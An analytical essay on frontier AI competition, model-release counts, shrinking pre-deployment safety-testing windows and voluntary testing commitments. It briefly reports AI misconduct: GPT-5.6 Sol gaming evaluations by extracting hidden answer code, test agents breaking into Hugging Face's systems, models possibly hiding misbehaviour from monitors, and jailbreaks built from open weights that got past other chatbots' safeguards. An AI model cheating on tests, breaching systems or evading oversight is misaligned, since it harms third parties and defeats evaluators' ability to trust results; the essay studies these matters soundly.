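Vipra and Korinek's analysis explains why the race had a small group at the front and a crowd behind it. Their point about economies of scale comes down to a short formula. If F is the fixed cost of training, n the number of users and v the small cost of serving each one, then:

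average cost per user = F/n + v

A common estimate puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $100 million. Ten million users would each have to cover $10 of that, while a hundred million would each have to cover $1. A newcomer with an equally good model and a tenth of the users would have to charge more or lose money.

Several other forces favour the largest companies. One model can write code, plan holidays and answer customers' letters, so a company that has trained it can enter many markets with small changes. Users' conversations provide data for improving it, though Vipra and Korinek consider this a minor advantage so far. Computing power is expensive and in short supply. They cite a report that Microsoft spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI, and an extrapolation in which, by 2036, the computing for a single model would cost more than US GDP. The extrapolation mainly suggests that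 the trend has to slow at some point.

These barriers are much lower behind the frontier, where older chips are good enough, more engineers have the necessary skills, and the models are smaller. Vipra and Korinek therefore expected a few companies to dominate the most advanced models, with intense competition below them. They note that a single producer would in theory be most efficient, because several companies training large models for the same tasks duplicate the cost. Li's complaint about China's hundred models was a version of this argument. But a single producer would also have great power over prices.

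The same economics can make companies hurry, because a company keeps an early lead only if it continues to invest. Vipra and Korinek note that Google and Anthropic were offering their chatbots free in 2023, and interpret this as an attempt to win users before competitors could.

A senior Google engineer had taken the opposite view in a memo that leaked in May 2023. He claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had lasting protection from competitors, because small models like Alpaca could come close to large ones by training on their output. Vipra and Korinek responded by citing experiments in which Gudibande and colleagues had found that such models copied ChatGPT's style but lacked its knowledge. Vipra and Korinek were right about 2023, when many groups could imitate a chatbot but none of them matched GPT-4.

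The later record is more mixed. No model has stayed in front for long since GPT-4 lost its lead, so being first did not secure a lasting technical lead for anyone. A latecomer could evidently get close to the front but not easily stay there. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on a measure by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By mid-September it had fallen to ninth as American companies released newer models.

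A stronger version of the memo's idea about training on other models' output has since appeared. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through aggressive "distillation", which means training one model on another's answers. This is an accusation by one side of a rivalry, and it doesn't show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation. The experiments of Gudibande and colleagues don't rule out the accusation, because they tested simple imitation in small models.

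### Whether competition makes AI less safe

Vipra and Korinek argue that competition tempts companies to spend less on safety and may also lead them to build dangerous abilities sooner to outdo each other, leaving governments and the public less time to react. They write that a monopoly held by a responsible company would be better than such competition, and that a few developers are easier to monitor than many.

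Bloomberg's account of Bard is some direct evidence that competition can lower safety standards. It describes Google relaxing its launch requirements within weeks of ChatGPT's release, after being much more patient when it had no popular competitor. But the account covers only one company, and the manager involved disputed part of it.

There are also serious arguments for competition, many of them made by Vipra and Korinek themselves. A monopolist earns high profits, which it can use to build more powerful models faster than several poorer companies could. Its customers can't easily leave, so it has less reason to fix faults. If most of the economy relies on one model, an error in it can affect search, customer service and medical advice at once, and the owner can ruin a business by cutting off its access. A dominant company would also have more money to lobby against safety rules.

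Having several developers also makes it possible to compare them. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley's criticism of LLaMA's documentation was harder to dismiss because they could point to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.

Open weights allow more scrutiny, but they can also expose other companies' models to attack. Vipra and Korinek describe how programmers used the weights of Meta's models to construct attacks that also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. They count this as a danger of open release, since one company's decision weakened the protection of all the others. The discovery was also useful, because the closed models already had the weakness and their developers could now work on it.

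Competition mainly puts pressure on the time before release, when a company can still hold a model back, but most of the outside scrutiny it encourages comes after release. For a chatbot on the company's own servers, discovering a mild fault late is tolerable because the company can correct it. Late discovery is much less useful if the model can do serious damage in its first week, or if people have already downloaded the weights. The argument for competition is therefore quite good for the biased answers and invented facts of 2023, but weaker for the dangerous abilities that ARC was looking for in GPT-4.

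Companies could agree among themselves to slow down, but this could be treated as collusion. Vipra and Korinek include release dates, alongside prices, among the things on which AI companies might collude. An agreement to delay models for safety could look much like an agreement to keep better products from customers. They suggest that competition authorities say in advance which safety agreements they would allow, and note that similar agreements to protect the environment have sometimes conflicted with competition law.

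### The counts from 2024 to 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index* counted 61 notable models from the United States in 2023, 21 from the European Union and 15 from China. For 2024, it counted 40 from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe. "Notable" is a narrow category, so the drop doesn't show that companies released fewer models overall.

Chinese organisations had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 "large models" by July 2025, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025). The figure from official filings is higher. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 records in China's registry of generative AI up to November 2025. Some of these records are for services that run someone else's model unchanged. However, the registry also omits many separate releases because it lists model families rather than versions. For example,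 DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry, although the company released them separately.

Derivatives have multiplied too. The Decoder reports that monthly uploads of fine-tuned models to Hugging Face peaked at nearly 6,000 in April 2025. In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models were based on Chinese models, which had taken over much of the role that Meta's LLaMA played in the spring of 2023.

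The Japanese newspaper Nikkei used a stricter method for September 2026. It counted 16 new models from ten leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, according to *不聽美企喊放慢？*, an article on Taiwan's United Daily News site (聯合新聞網). Nikkei included image and voice models but left out any that a company had adapted from another developer's work, a rule that would have excluded Alpaca.

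NDTV compares the sixteen Chinese models released in September with "at least 10-12" from the main American laboratories that month. These numbers don't establish a Chinese lead, because they measure different things. NDTV's American figure includes updates, variants and "specialized reasoning sub-tiers", and NDTV doesn't attribute it to Nikkei. The Chinese figure also includes variants, since several companies released smaller and cheaper versions of models they already had, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The ten Chinese companies averaged 1.6 models each, while the five American companies that NDTV names averaged 2 to 2.4.

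A longer series from BenchLM, a website that tracks AI tests, suggests the opposite. It covers only language models, and lists 59 from American companies and 39 from eight Chinese companies in the first nine months of 2026. The Chinese total by quarter was 2, then 17, then 20. The real jump after March was probably smaller, because Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and a new version of Moonshot's Kimi would alone account for both first-quarter models, and other Chinese companies were also trying to launch something for the Lunar New Year.

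Journalists often count only the models that attract attention. The Los Angeles Times' *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’* (2026) listed five important Chinese models in eight weeks that summer, including a video generator, or about 0.6 a week. BenchLM's count for the third quarter works out to 1.5 a week, and Nikkei's count for September to 3.7. The periods overlap only partly, but most of the difference comes from the counting rules.

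Stanford HAI counted an average of 2.9 foundation model releases a week worldwide in 2023. If Nikkei's figure is typical, ten Chinese companies now release models faster than all the developers on Stanford's list combined did that year. But Nikkei's figure covers only one month, which is a weak basis for that conclusion, and Nikkei may have counted each version of a model separately, while Stanford gave some model families a single entry.

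ChatGPT's proof that people want chatbots has become less important as an explanation since 2023, and in China price now drives many of the releases. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, process far more text than chatbots, so their users look for cheap models. Analysts quoted by Báo Mới said that each new generation sets a lower price floor and that customers have little loyalty to any one model. A company that keeps its old prices can lose its users in weeks, so it releases another version. This is closer to the competition that Vipra and Korinek expected behind the frontier than to the struggle for first place.

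It has become harder to say when a model was released, because people sometimes use it before its developer announces it. Bing's users had talked to GPT-4 for five weeks before OpenAI announced it. In early 2026 an anonymous model called Pony Alpha impressed programmers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, before Zhipu AI revealed that it was GLM-5. On 23 September another anonymous model, Space Bunny Alpha, appeared on the same site, and observers believe it came from the Chinese company MiniMax.

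## How much time safety evaluators had, and what short tests miss

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training the model. Two years later, some of the people who tested OpenAI's models for dangerous abilities said they were getting only days to do it. Testing time probably shrank, but the two figures measure different things, so it is hard to tell by how much.

### Three intervals

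The time from the end of training to release is the longest anyone could have spent testing the finished model before release. For Llama 2, it was under three weeks.

Internal testing is the time a developer's own staff spend looking for dangers. It can begin before training ends, as it did with GPT-4.

External access, or the evaluation window, is the time outside testers have with a model before its release, though they may not spend all of it testing. METR, the nonprofit that grew out of ARC's evaluation team, received GPT-5 four weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025 and spent three weeks evaluating it.

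These intervals can differ widely for a single model. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, about ten weeks after outside red-teamers began using early versions. But OpenAI squeezed its own safety tests into one week, according to a Washington Post report summarised by The Decoder. The Post, which had three sources, reported that some members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry a new set of tests for catastrophic risks because management had already fixed a launch date in May. A representative of the team responsible said that staff had completed the tests, but on a compressed timetable. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* quotes one of the Post's anonymous sources as saying that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

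So GPT-4o had either ten weeks of testing or one, depending on which testers a reader asks about.

### The Financial Times investigation

In April 2025 the Financial Times published an investigation by Cristina Criddle into OpenAI's testing. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces the article. Eight people familiar with the company's tests told the newspaper that testing had become less thorough, with too little time and money for finding and reducing risks. Staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models. Some testers had less than a week to check o3, a model designed for complex reasoning, which OpenAI hoped to release as early as the following week.

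People familiar with GPT-4 said its testers had six months. One of those testers said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The article's sources attributed the shorter schedule to "competitive pressures" from companies such as Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

OpenAI replied that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating tests. It said it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

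The eight sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot tell how many of them tested the same model. But OpenAI disputed only that testing had become worse, not that it had become shorter.

The comparison with GPT-4 is less reliable. The Financial Times (2023) had earlier described a group of outside experts who probed that model over six months, so "six months" is probably the length of the whole programme, whereas "less than a week" is the time some individual testers had with o3. An individual GPT-4 tester may have had much less than six months, although the remark about the second month suggests that at least some had more than eight weeks.

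### The published record

Developers and evaluators have published how long evaluators had access to some models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists many of these times. Miclchen had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 compile the list from system cards and evaluators' reports, then spot-checked and corrected the entries. The list is second-hand evidence, and miclchen tells readers to check the originals.

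At least two entries agree with other accounts. METR confirms the four weeks for GPT-5. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a footnote, they write that the two groups that tested Sonnet 4.5, the research organisation Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had less than a week.

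For the most recent entry, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes "multiple weeks" of looking for weaknesses and strengthening the safeguards.

A blank in the table means that none of the sources named in that row gives a figure. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and SecureBio is a nonprofit that works on biological risks.

| Model | Release | Training to release | Internal testing | External access | Source |
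|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 7 months | 6 or 8 months | 6 months for the expert group as a whole | OpenAI's technical report and system card; Financial Times |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Under 3 weeks | | | Meta's model card |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | | | "A number of weeks" | miclchen |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | | 1 week, reportedly | About 10 weeks, inferred from dates | The Decoder; miclchen |
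| o1-preview | September 2024 | | | 6 days (METR) | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | | | 7 days (METR) | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | | | About 1 week (METR) | miclchen |
| o3 | April 2025 | | | 15 days to 3 weeks (METR); under a week for some testers | miclchen; Goldbach |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | | | 1 week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | | | 4 weeks (METR) | METR |
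| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | | | Under a week (AISI, Apollo) | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | | | 2 weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | | | 8 days (AISI); 1 week (CAISI) | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | | 3 working days (AISI); 1 week (CAISI) | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | | | 8 days (SecureBio) | miclchen |
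| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 (preview) | | "Multiple weeks" | | OpenAI |

For the models listed since September 2024, external evaluators had between three working days and four weeks, with no steady trend. METR had nearly five times as long with GPT-5 as with o1-preview a year earlier. Many other models had outside testers but no published access time, so the listed models may not be typical. Some of the figures also count calendar time, while others count time spent testing.

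Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given external evaluators more than 20 business days, the length that the EU's code of practice calls appropriate for most evaluations. METR had four weeks with GPT-5, or 20 weekdays. The red teams for GPT-4 and GPT-4o worked for longer, so the finding seems to apply to organisations that run formal evaluations and not to the individual experts OpenAI recruited.

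OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) claims the company's "most extensive evaluation period yet" but doesn't say how many days it lasted. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI also slowed the release of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to add safety tests.

### What testers do with more time

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses. In that time, evaluators can run public benchmarks and try known jailbreaks, but they usually can't design new tests or adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model.

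Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card.

More time also helps testers find abilities that a model does not show at first. A model may fail a dangerous task because it lacks the right tools, because the tester worded the request badly, or because its developer trained it to refuse. Fine-tuning the model on specialist material is one way to check whether it has the ability. OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models customised in this way, for example by training one on virology data. But according to the Financial Times, it did so only to a limited extent and with an older, weaker model.

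The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini said a fine-tuned GPT-4o had solved one biological task, but gave no such result for newer models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the Financial Times that skipping these tests could lead companies to underestimate the worst risks. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed procedure for them and that it was confident in its methods. The tests are slow and expensive because a company has to hire experts, assemble data and set aside engineers and computing power.

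A model can fail a test because a tool crashes or the instructions are ambiguous, which makes it appear less capable than it is. Testers need time to investigate these failures and rerun the tests. They also have to repeat tests the model passed, because it can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

Apparent successes can mislead too. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on what it did with those attempts:

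| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, even though it had unusually good access, including to the final version of the model and its unedited reasoning. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not far beyond existing models. More days with Sol might have helped METR sort out individual attempts, but it also needed longer and more secure tasks, which evaluators can prepare before a model arrives.

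Finding a danger helps the public only if the developer has time to act on it. OpenAI had that time with GPT-4. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that the chemist Andrew White's findings about chemical weapons allowed the company to stop the model from giving dangerous answers on the subject before the wider release. Later schedules left less time. METR gave OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the release, and those on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before. OpenAI would have had less than a week to correct a serious fault unless it postponed the launch.

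The developer must also leave time to test the corrected version. OpenAI's safety reports refer to tests on "near-final" models, and a former member of its technical staff told the Financial Times that releasing a different model from the one tested was bad practice. OpenAI said the versions were "basically identical". But in April 2026, AISI could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed a problem and that its own campaigns with outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not verify this.

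A longer window doesn't solve this by itself. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may change its model so much over 20 business days that the testers' version is out of date by launch. The developer could stop making changes, or give testers a second, shorter period with the finished model.

Better access can partly compensate for a short testing period. If evaluators can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token, they need fewer repeated attempts to estimate how often it will succeed at a task. But deeper access takes longer to use. Even with more time, sending questions to a model won't reliably uncover a hidden backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

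### A model of missed dangers

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a mathematical account of how testing falls behind. They place dangers on one scale, y, from mild to severe. An AI model's true level at a given time is yₜ. Its evaluators don't know that level and report ŷ, the highest level that any of their tests detects. The function r(y) describes how sensitive their tests are at each point on the scale. The chance that the reported level is no higher than y is then

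F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ.

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between y and the model's true level. F is close to zero when there are many good tests in that range, so the evaluators are unlikely to stop at y. If there are none, F is one, and they will certainly miss everything above y.

Suppose a company has promised to hold back any model at or above a threshold y*. The chance that its tests detect the crossing is 1 − F(y*). If the tests have the same sensitivity k everywhere, this becomes

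1 − exp(−k(yₜ − y*)).

The chance of detection is zero when a model has just reached the threshold, and it rises only as later models move further past it. With a sensitivity of k = 0.5, evaluators have a 63% chance of noticing once a model is two units beyond the threshold. Bova and colleagues call this delay a lag. They also calculate the bias, which is the average gap between the reported level and the true one. If sensitivity is constant, the bias approaches 1/k, so tests half as sensitive underestimate the danger by twice as much.

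In simulations by Bova and colleagues, the two main causes of bias and lag are uncertainty about how AI capabilities will develop and competition between developers. Competition may prevent evaluators from building up enough resources for good tests, or prevent a company from acting on good results. The researchers recommend dividing investment between tests close to the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers that models have not yet reached.

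The model simplifies by giving each system a single place on the scale, even though a system that is excellent at hacking and poor at chemistry has no obvious place there. It also assumes that tests never raise a false alarm. Bova and colleagues admit that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to measure. Their equations explain why evaluations tend to give a lower limit on danger, but can't be used to calculate how much GPT-5's evaluators missed.

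### An example in days

Bova and colleagues measure progress in levels of danger, not days of testing. A separate and much simpler calculation gives an idea of what a longer window might be worth. Suppose a model has one dangerous capability, testers have the same chance of discovering it every day, and discovery takes m days on average. The chance of finding it within t days is

P(t) = 1 − exp(−t/m).

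The GPT-4 tester's remark about the second month is a reason to try m = 60. The last column shows the results if better tools halve the average.

| Length of test | Average of 60 days | Average of 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% | 21% |
| 28 days | 37% | 61% |
| 180 days | 95% | Over 99% |

On these assumptions, a week-long test misses the capability about nine times out of ten, or about four times out of five if the testers' tools work twice as fast. To find it as reliably in seven days as in 180, testers would need tools about 26 times as fast.

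The 60-day figure rests on an anecdote from one anonymous person, who did not say how long discoveries took on average. Testers may have found many other dangers in the first week, and they could not report any that they never found. A week would be enough 30% of the time if the average were 20 days, and 4% of the time if it were 180 days.

The assumption of a constant daily chance is also doubtful, because testers spend their first days setting up equipment and learning how a model behaves. This makes very short tests worse than the formula suggests. But the formula covers only one team. Four teams working independently for a week would have the same 37% chance as one team working for four weeks, though they would probably try many of the same things.

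### Replies to the criticism

OpenAI defends shorter tests mainly by pointing to automation. Before the general release of GPT-5.6, it used about 700,000 GPU-hours on programs that searched for jailbreaks, more than eight times the computing used to pre-train LLaMA-7B. A company can spread that work over thousands of chips, finish in days, and try more prompts than any human red team could.

This is a good reply for jailbreaks, because a program can quickly check whether an attack worked. It is less convincing for new kinds of danger, which someone has to think of first. METR's difficulties with GPT-5.6 Sol also show that people may need a long time to interpret results that computers produce quickly.

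Experience with similar models is a better reason for a short test. METR had concluded from its work on GPT-5 that further small improvements were unlikely to create dangers from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves and operate without human control. When OpenAI sent it GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, METR mainly had to establish that the new model was a small improvement. It found no critical changes in what the model could access, how it was built or what its training rewarded, and it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. After two weeks, METR judged the release low-risk.

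The argument depends on the quality of the original evaluation, and METR's study of GPT-5 had not covered misuse or chemical and biological weapons. The argument also fails when a model is much more capable than the last one. OpenAI calls Astra a significant step up in its ability to attack computer systems, so tests of GPT-5.6 could not establish how dangerous Astra was.

The strongest argument for accepting a short evaluation window is that a company can keep learning after release, as OpenAI and Microsoft could from Bing Chat's first users. OpenAI starts with strict safeguards and adjusts them based on real use, an approach it calls "iterative deployment." One of GPT-5.6's safeguards is a second model that checks whether conversations could lead to harm. OpenAI says it can update parts of this system quickly, without training a new filter from scratch.

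OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), it gave the model to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026, at the request of the US government. The general release followed thirteen days later. During the preview, partners and outside experts tested the safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened them. The preview exposed far fewer people to any remaining faults than a general release would have.

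Like other scrutiny after release, gradual deployment works better for mild faults than for dangerous abilities or open weights. It can also begin too late. In July 2026, before OpenAI had released Astra, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, since the break-in, staff can use a new version only after it passes alignment tests, and at first only in a restricted form. An evaluation window that ends on the release date would not have protected Hugging Face.

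METR adds that no test of this kind can answer some questions. If a future model shows fewer signs of misbehaviour, it may be safer, or it may have learned to hide them from the developer's monitoring. Outsiders can't tell which without deep access to the company's internal systems. METR has therefore begun longer studies of whole companies. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two in 2026, one from February to March and one from August to October.

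### Whether competition shortened the tests

The Financial Times's sources, who were in a position to know, said competition was the reason for the shorter tests. The Post's account of GPT-4o is consistent with this, since management set the release date first and the safety team had to work to it. The shorter evaluation times alone would not establish that competition was the cause.

GPT-4 is a poor baseline for judging later evaluation times. It was a large advance over earlier public models and OpenAI had never tested anything like it, so a long evaluation made sense. Later models were often smaller advances, and their testers could reuse old methods. Even without competitors, OpenAI would probably have spent less time testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than GPT-4.

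There were also more models to test. METR's list contains one report from 2023, three from 2024 and nine from 2025. A small organisation that has to cover three times as many reports in a year may spend less time on each, even if developers don't rush it. Competition could have contributed to this too, if companies released models more often to keep up with each other, but then it would have shortened the tests without anyone deciding to cut a safety check.

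The timing of these changes also doesn't match competitive pressure very well. Competition among developers did not ease between September 2024 and August 2025, yet METR's access to OpenAI's new models grew from six days to four weeks. Astra's delay came while Anthropic and Google were also releasing strong models. Something else mattered more in both cases, perhaps the size of the expected advance or government attention.

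Internal schedules would be much better evidence. If they showed that a company had planned four weeks of tests and then cut them to one after a rival announced a launch date, the explanation would be hard to doubt. No developer has published such records.

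## Attempts to secure time for testing, from the 2023 pause letter to the delays of 2026

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Companies and governments made many promises about testing over the next two years, but hardly any included a length of time.

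### The pause letter

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the 2023 pause letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI. The letter described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could understand or reliably control. During the proposed pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. If the companies could not quickly agree to pause, the signatories wanted governments to make them.

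The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about advanced AI for two decades, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that a pause would hold back useful work. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

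Altman had a point, because nobody can be sure how powerful a model will be until someone has trained it. Computing power would have been a workable substitute measure, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much it had used for GPT-4, so other laboratories could not have known what the limit was.

The letter was not binding, and no major laboratory announced a pause. Over the next six months Google released PaLM 2, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2. None of these outperformed GPT-4, so they did not break the letter's terms. But Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it later advertised as better than GPT-4. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, though he did not present this as a concession to the signatories. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

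Dario Amodei of Anthropic still thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that nobody could have used the extra time well, because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is too dismissive, because ARC had just tested GPT-4 without being able to fine-tune it or see the final version, and six months would have been enough to do both if OpenAI had allowed it. But he is probably right that researchers can learn much more about misbehaviour from the models of 2026.

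### Promises to test, without a period

Companies and governments made four sets of promises between July and December 2023. Two of them use "effective compute", the computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.

| Date in 2023 | Promise | Who made it | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | White House commitments | Seven American companies, joined by eight more in September | Internal and external testing before release |
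| 19 September | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months; a pause if safeguards fell behind |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley summit agreement on testing | Leading AI companies and a group of governments that did not include China | A role for governments in testing new frontier models before and after release |
| 18 December | Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Tests at every doubling of effective compute; no release of a model rated above "medium" risk after safeguards |

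All four attempts were voluntary. The White House commitments on testing applied only to models more powerful than any already released. Since no model overtook GPT-4 until early 2024, on a strict reading they covered no language model released in the rest of 2023. The Bletchley agreement left companies and governments to negotiate the terms of access later. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute still had only three working days to test one version of Claude.

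Anthropic and OpenAI made what are often called if-then commitments, which require a company to have certain safeguards before going further if a model reaches a certain level of danger. The three-month interval in Anthropic's policy set how often it tested, not how long the tests lasted. A company could comply whether it tested for three days or three months.

Leaving the testing period open is defensible, since a small update needs less testing than a model with new abilities. But under an if-then commitment, a company can release a model if tests find no dangerous ability. A hurried test is more likely to miss one and so makes release easier, and the company that wants to release the model decides when testing is finished.

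The companies' wording on outside testers is also loose. Anthropic and Google DeepMind currently promise external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible", according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). A developer with a launch in ten days could honestly say that an outside evaluation was not feasible.

### How the promises changed

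In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote a policy that had committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Semafor reported that Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company is most tempted to cut testing short when a rival is close, so the new condition removes the commitment when it is most needed. Anthropic might reply that pausing alone, with a less careful company just behind, would only let that company take the lead.

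Those two changes attracted attention. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, looked for the ones that didn't. He collected every public version he could find of the safety frameworks of twelve developers, and followed 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what the company would test, what result would trigger action, or how firmly the company bound itself. He then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn of the change:

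strict silent rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) / all material changes

Developers clearly announced about 36% of material changes, partly announced 34% and did not mention 30%. The strict rate of unannounced changes, 64%, includes the partly announced ones, while the lenient rate, 30%, does not. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By the strict measure, developers did not clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them.

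These figures warrant some caution. A model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, other checks also used models, and no person coded the changes independently of Zhu. Under his rules, a commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as weaker, which raises the share of weakenings. The commitments cover security and governance as well as testing. Anybody could find a "silent" change by comparing the two texts. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison for every revision of its policy since version 2.2, so its February change was a weakening but not a silent one.

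Karnofsky (2024) defended the frameworks in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, before most of these revisions. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, compared them to the first version of a software product, which a company tries out and improves as it notices problems. He argued that waiting for mature research could take decades, and that critics should look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the open questions. That was a fair defence of vague early drafts, but it depends on the revisions being improvements, and Zhu's results suggest that most of them demanded less of the company. Companies may have been right to drop some promises because they were unworkable, but a reader can't judge that if the company doesn't mention the change.

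### Twenty business days

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind published in May 2023 with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities, proposed making evaluation a set part of the development schedule. Developers would test models for dangerous abilities, and for a tendency to use them harmfully, before and during training and again before deployment. Outside researchers and auditors would get access before a model's release, and the results would inform the decision whether to release it.

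The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most model evaluations, which is longer than most outside evaluators have had.

The code applies to models with systemic risk and binds only the companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The AI Act still requires companies that don't sign to evaluate their models, but they can try to show in other ways that their testing was adequate. Signatories must use independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

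The European Commission's AI Office enforces the Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike Chinese regulators, who approve public chatbots before release, it does not approve models in advance, so a company could release a model after a week of testing and justify the decision later. Its lawyers could also dispute what "appropriate" means. Even so, a company that allows five days now has to explain why it didn't need twenty, which none of the promises of 2023 required.

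### The delays of 2026

In the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to delay their own work.

| Announced or reported | Developer | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it had further safeguards |
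| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days |

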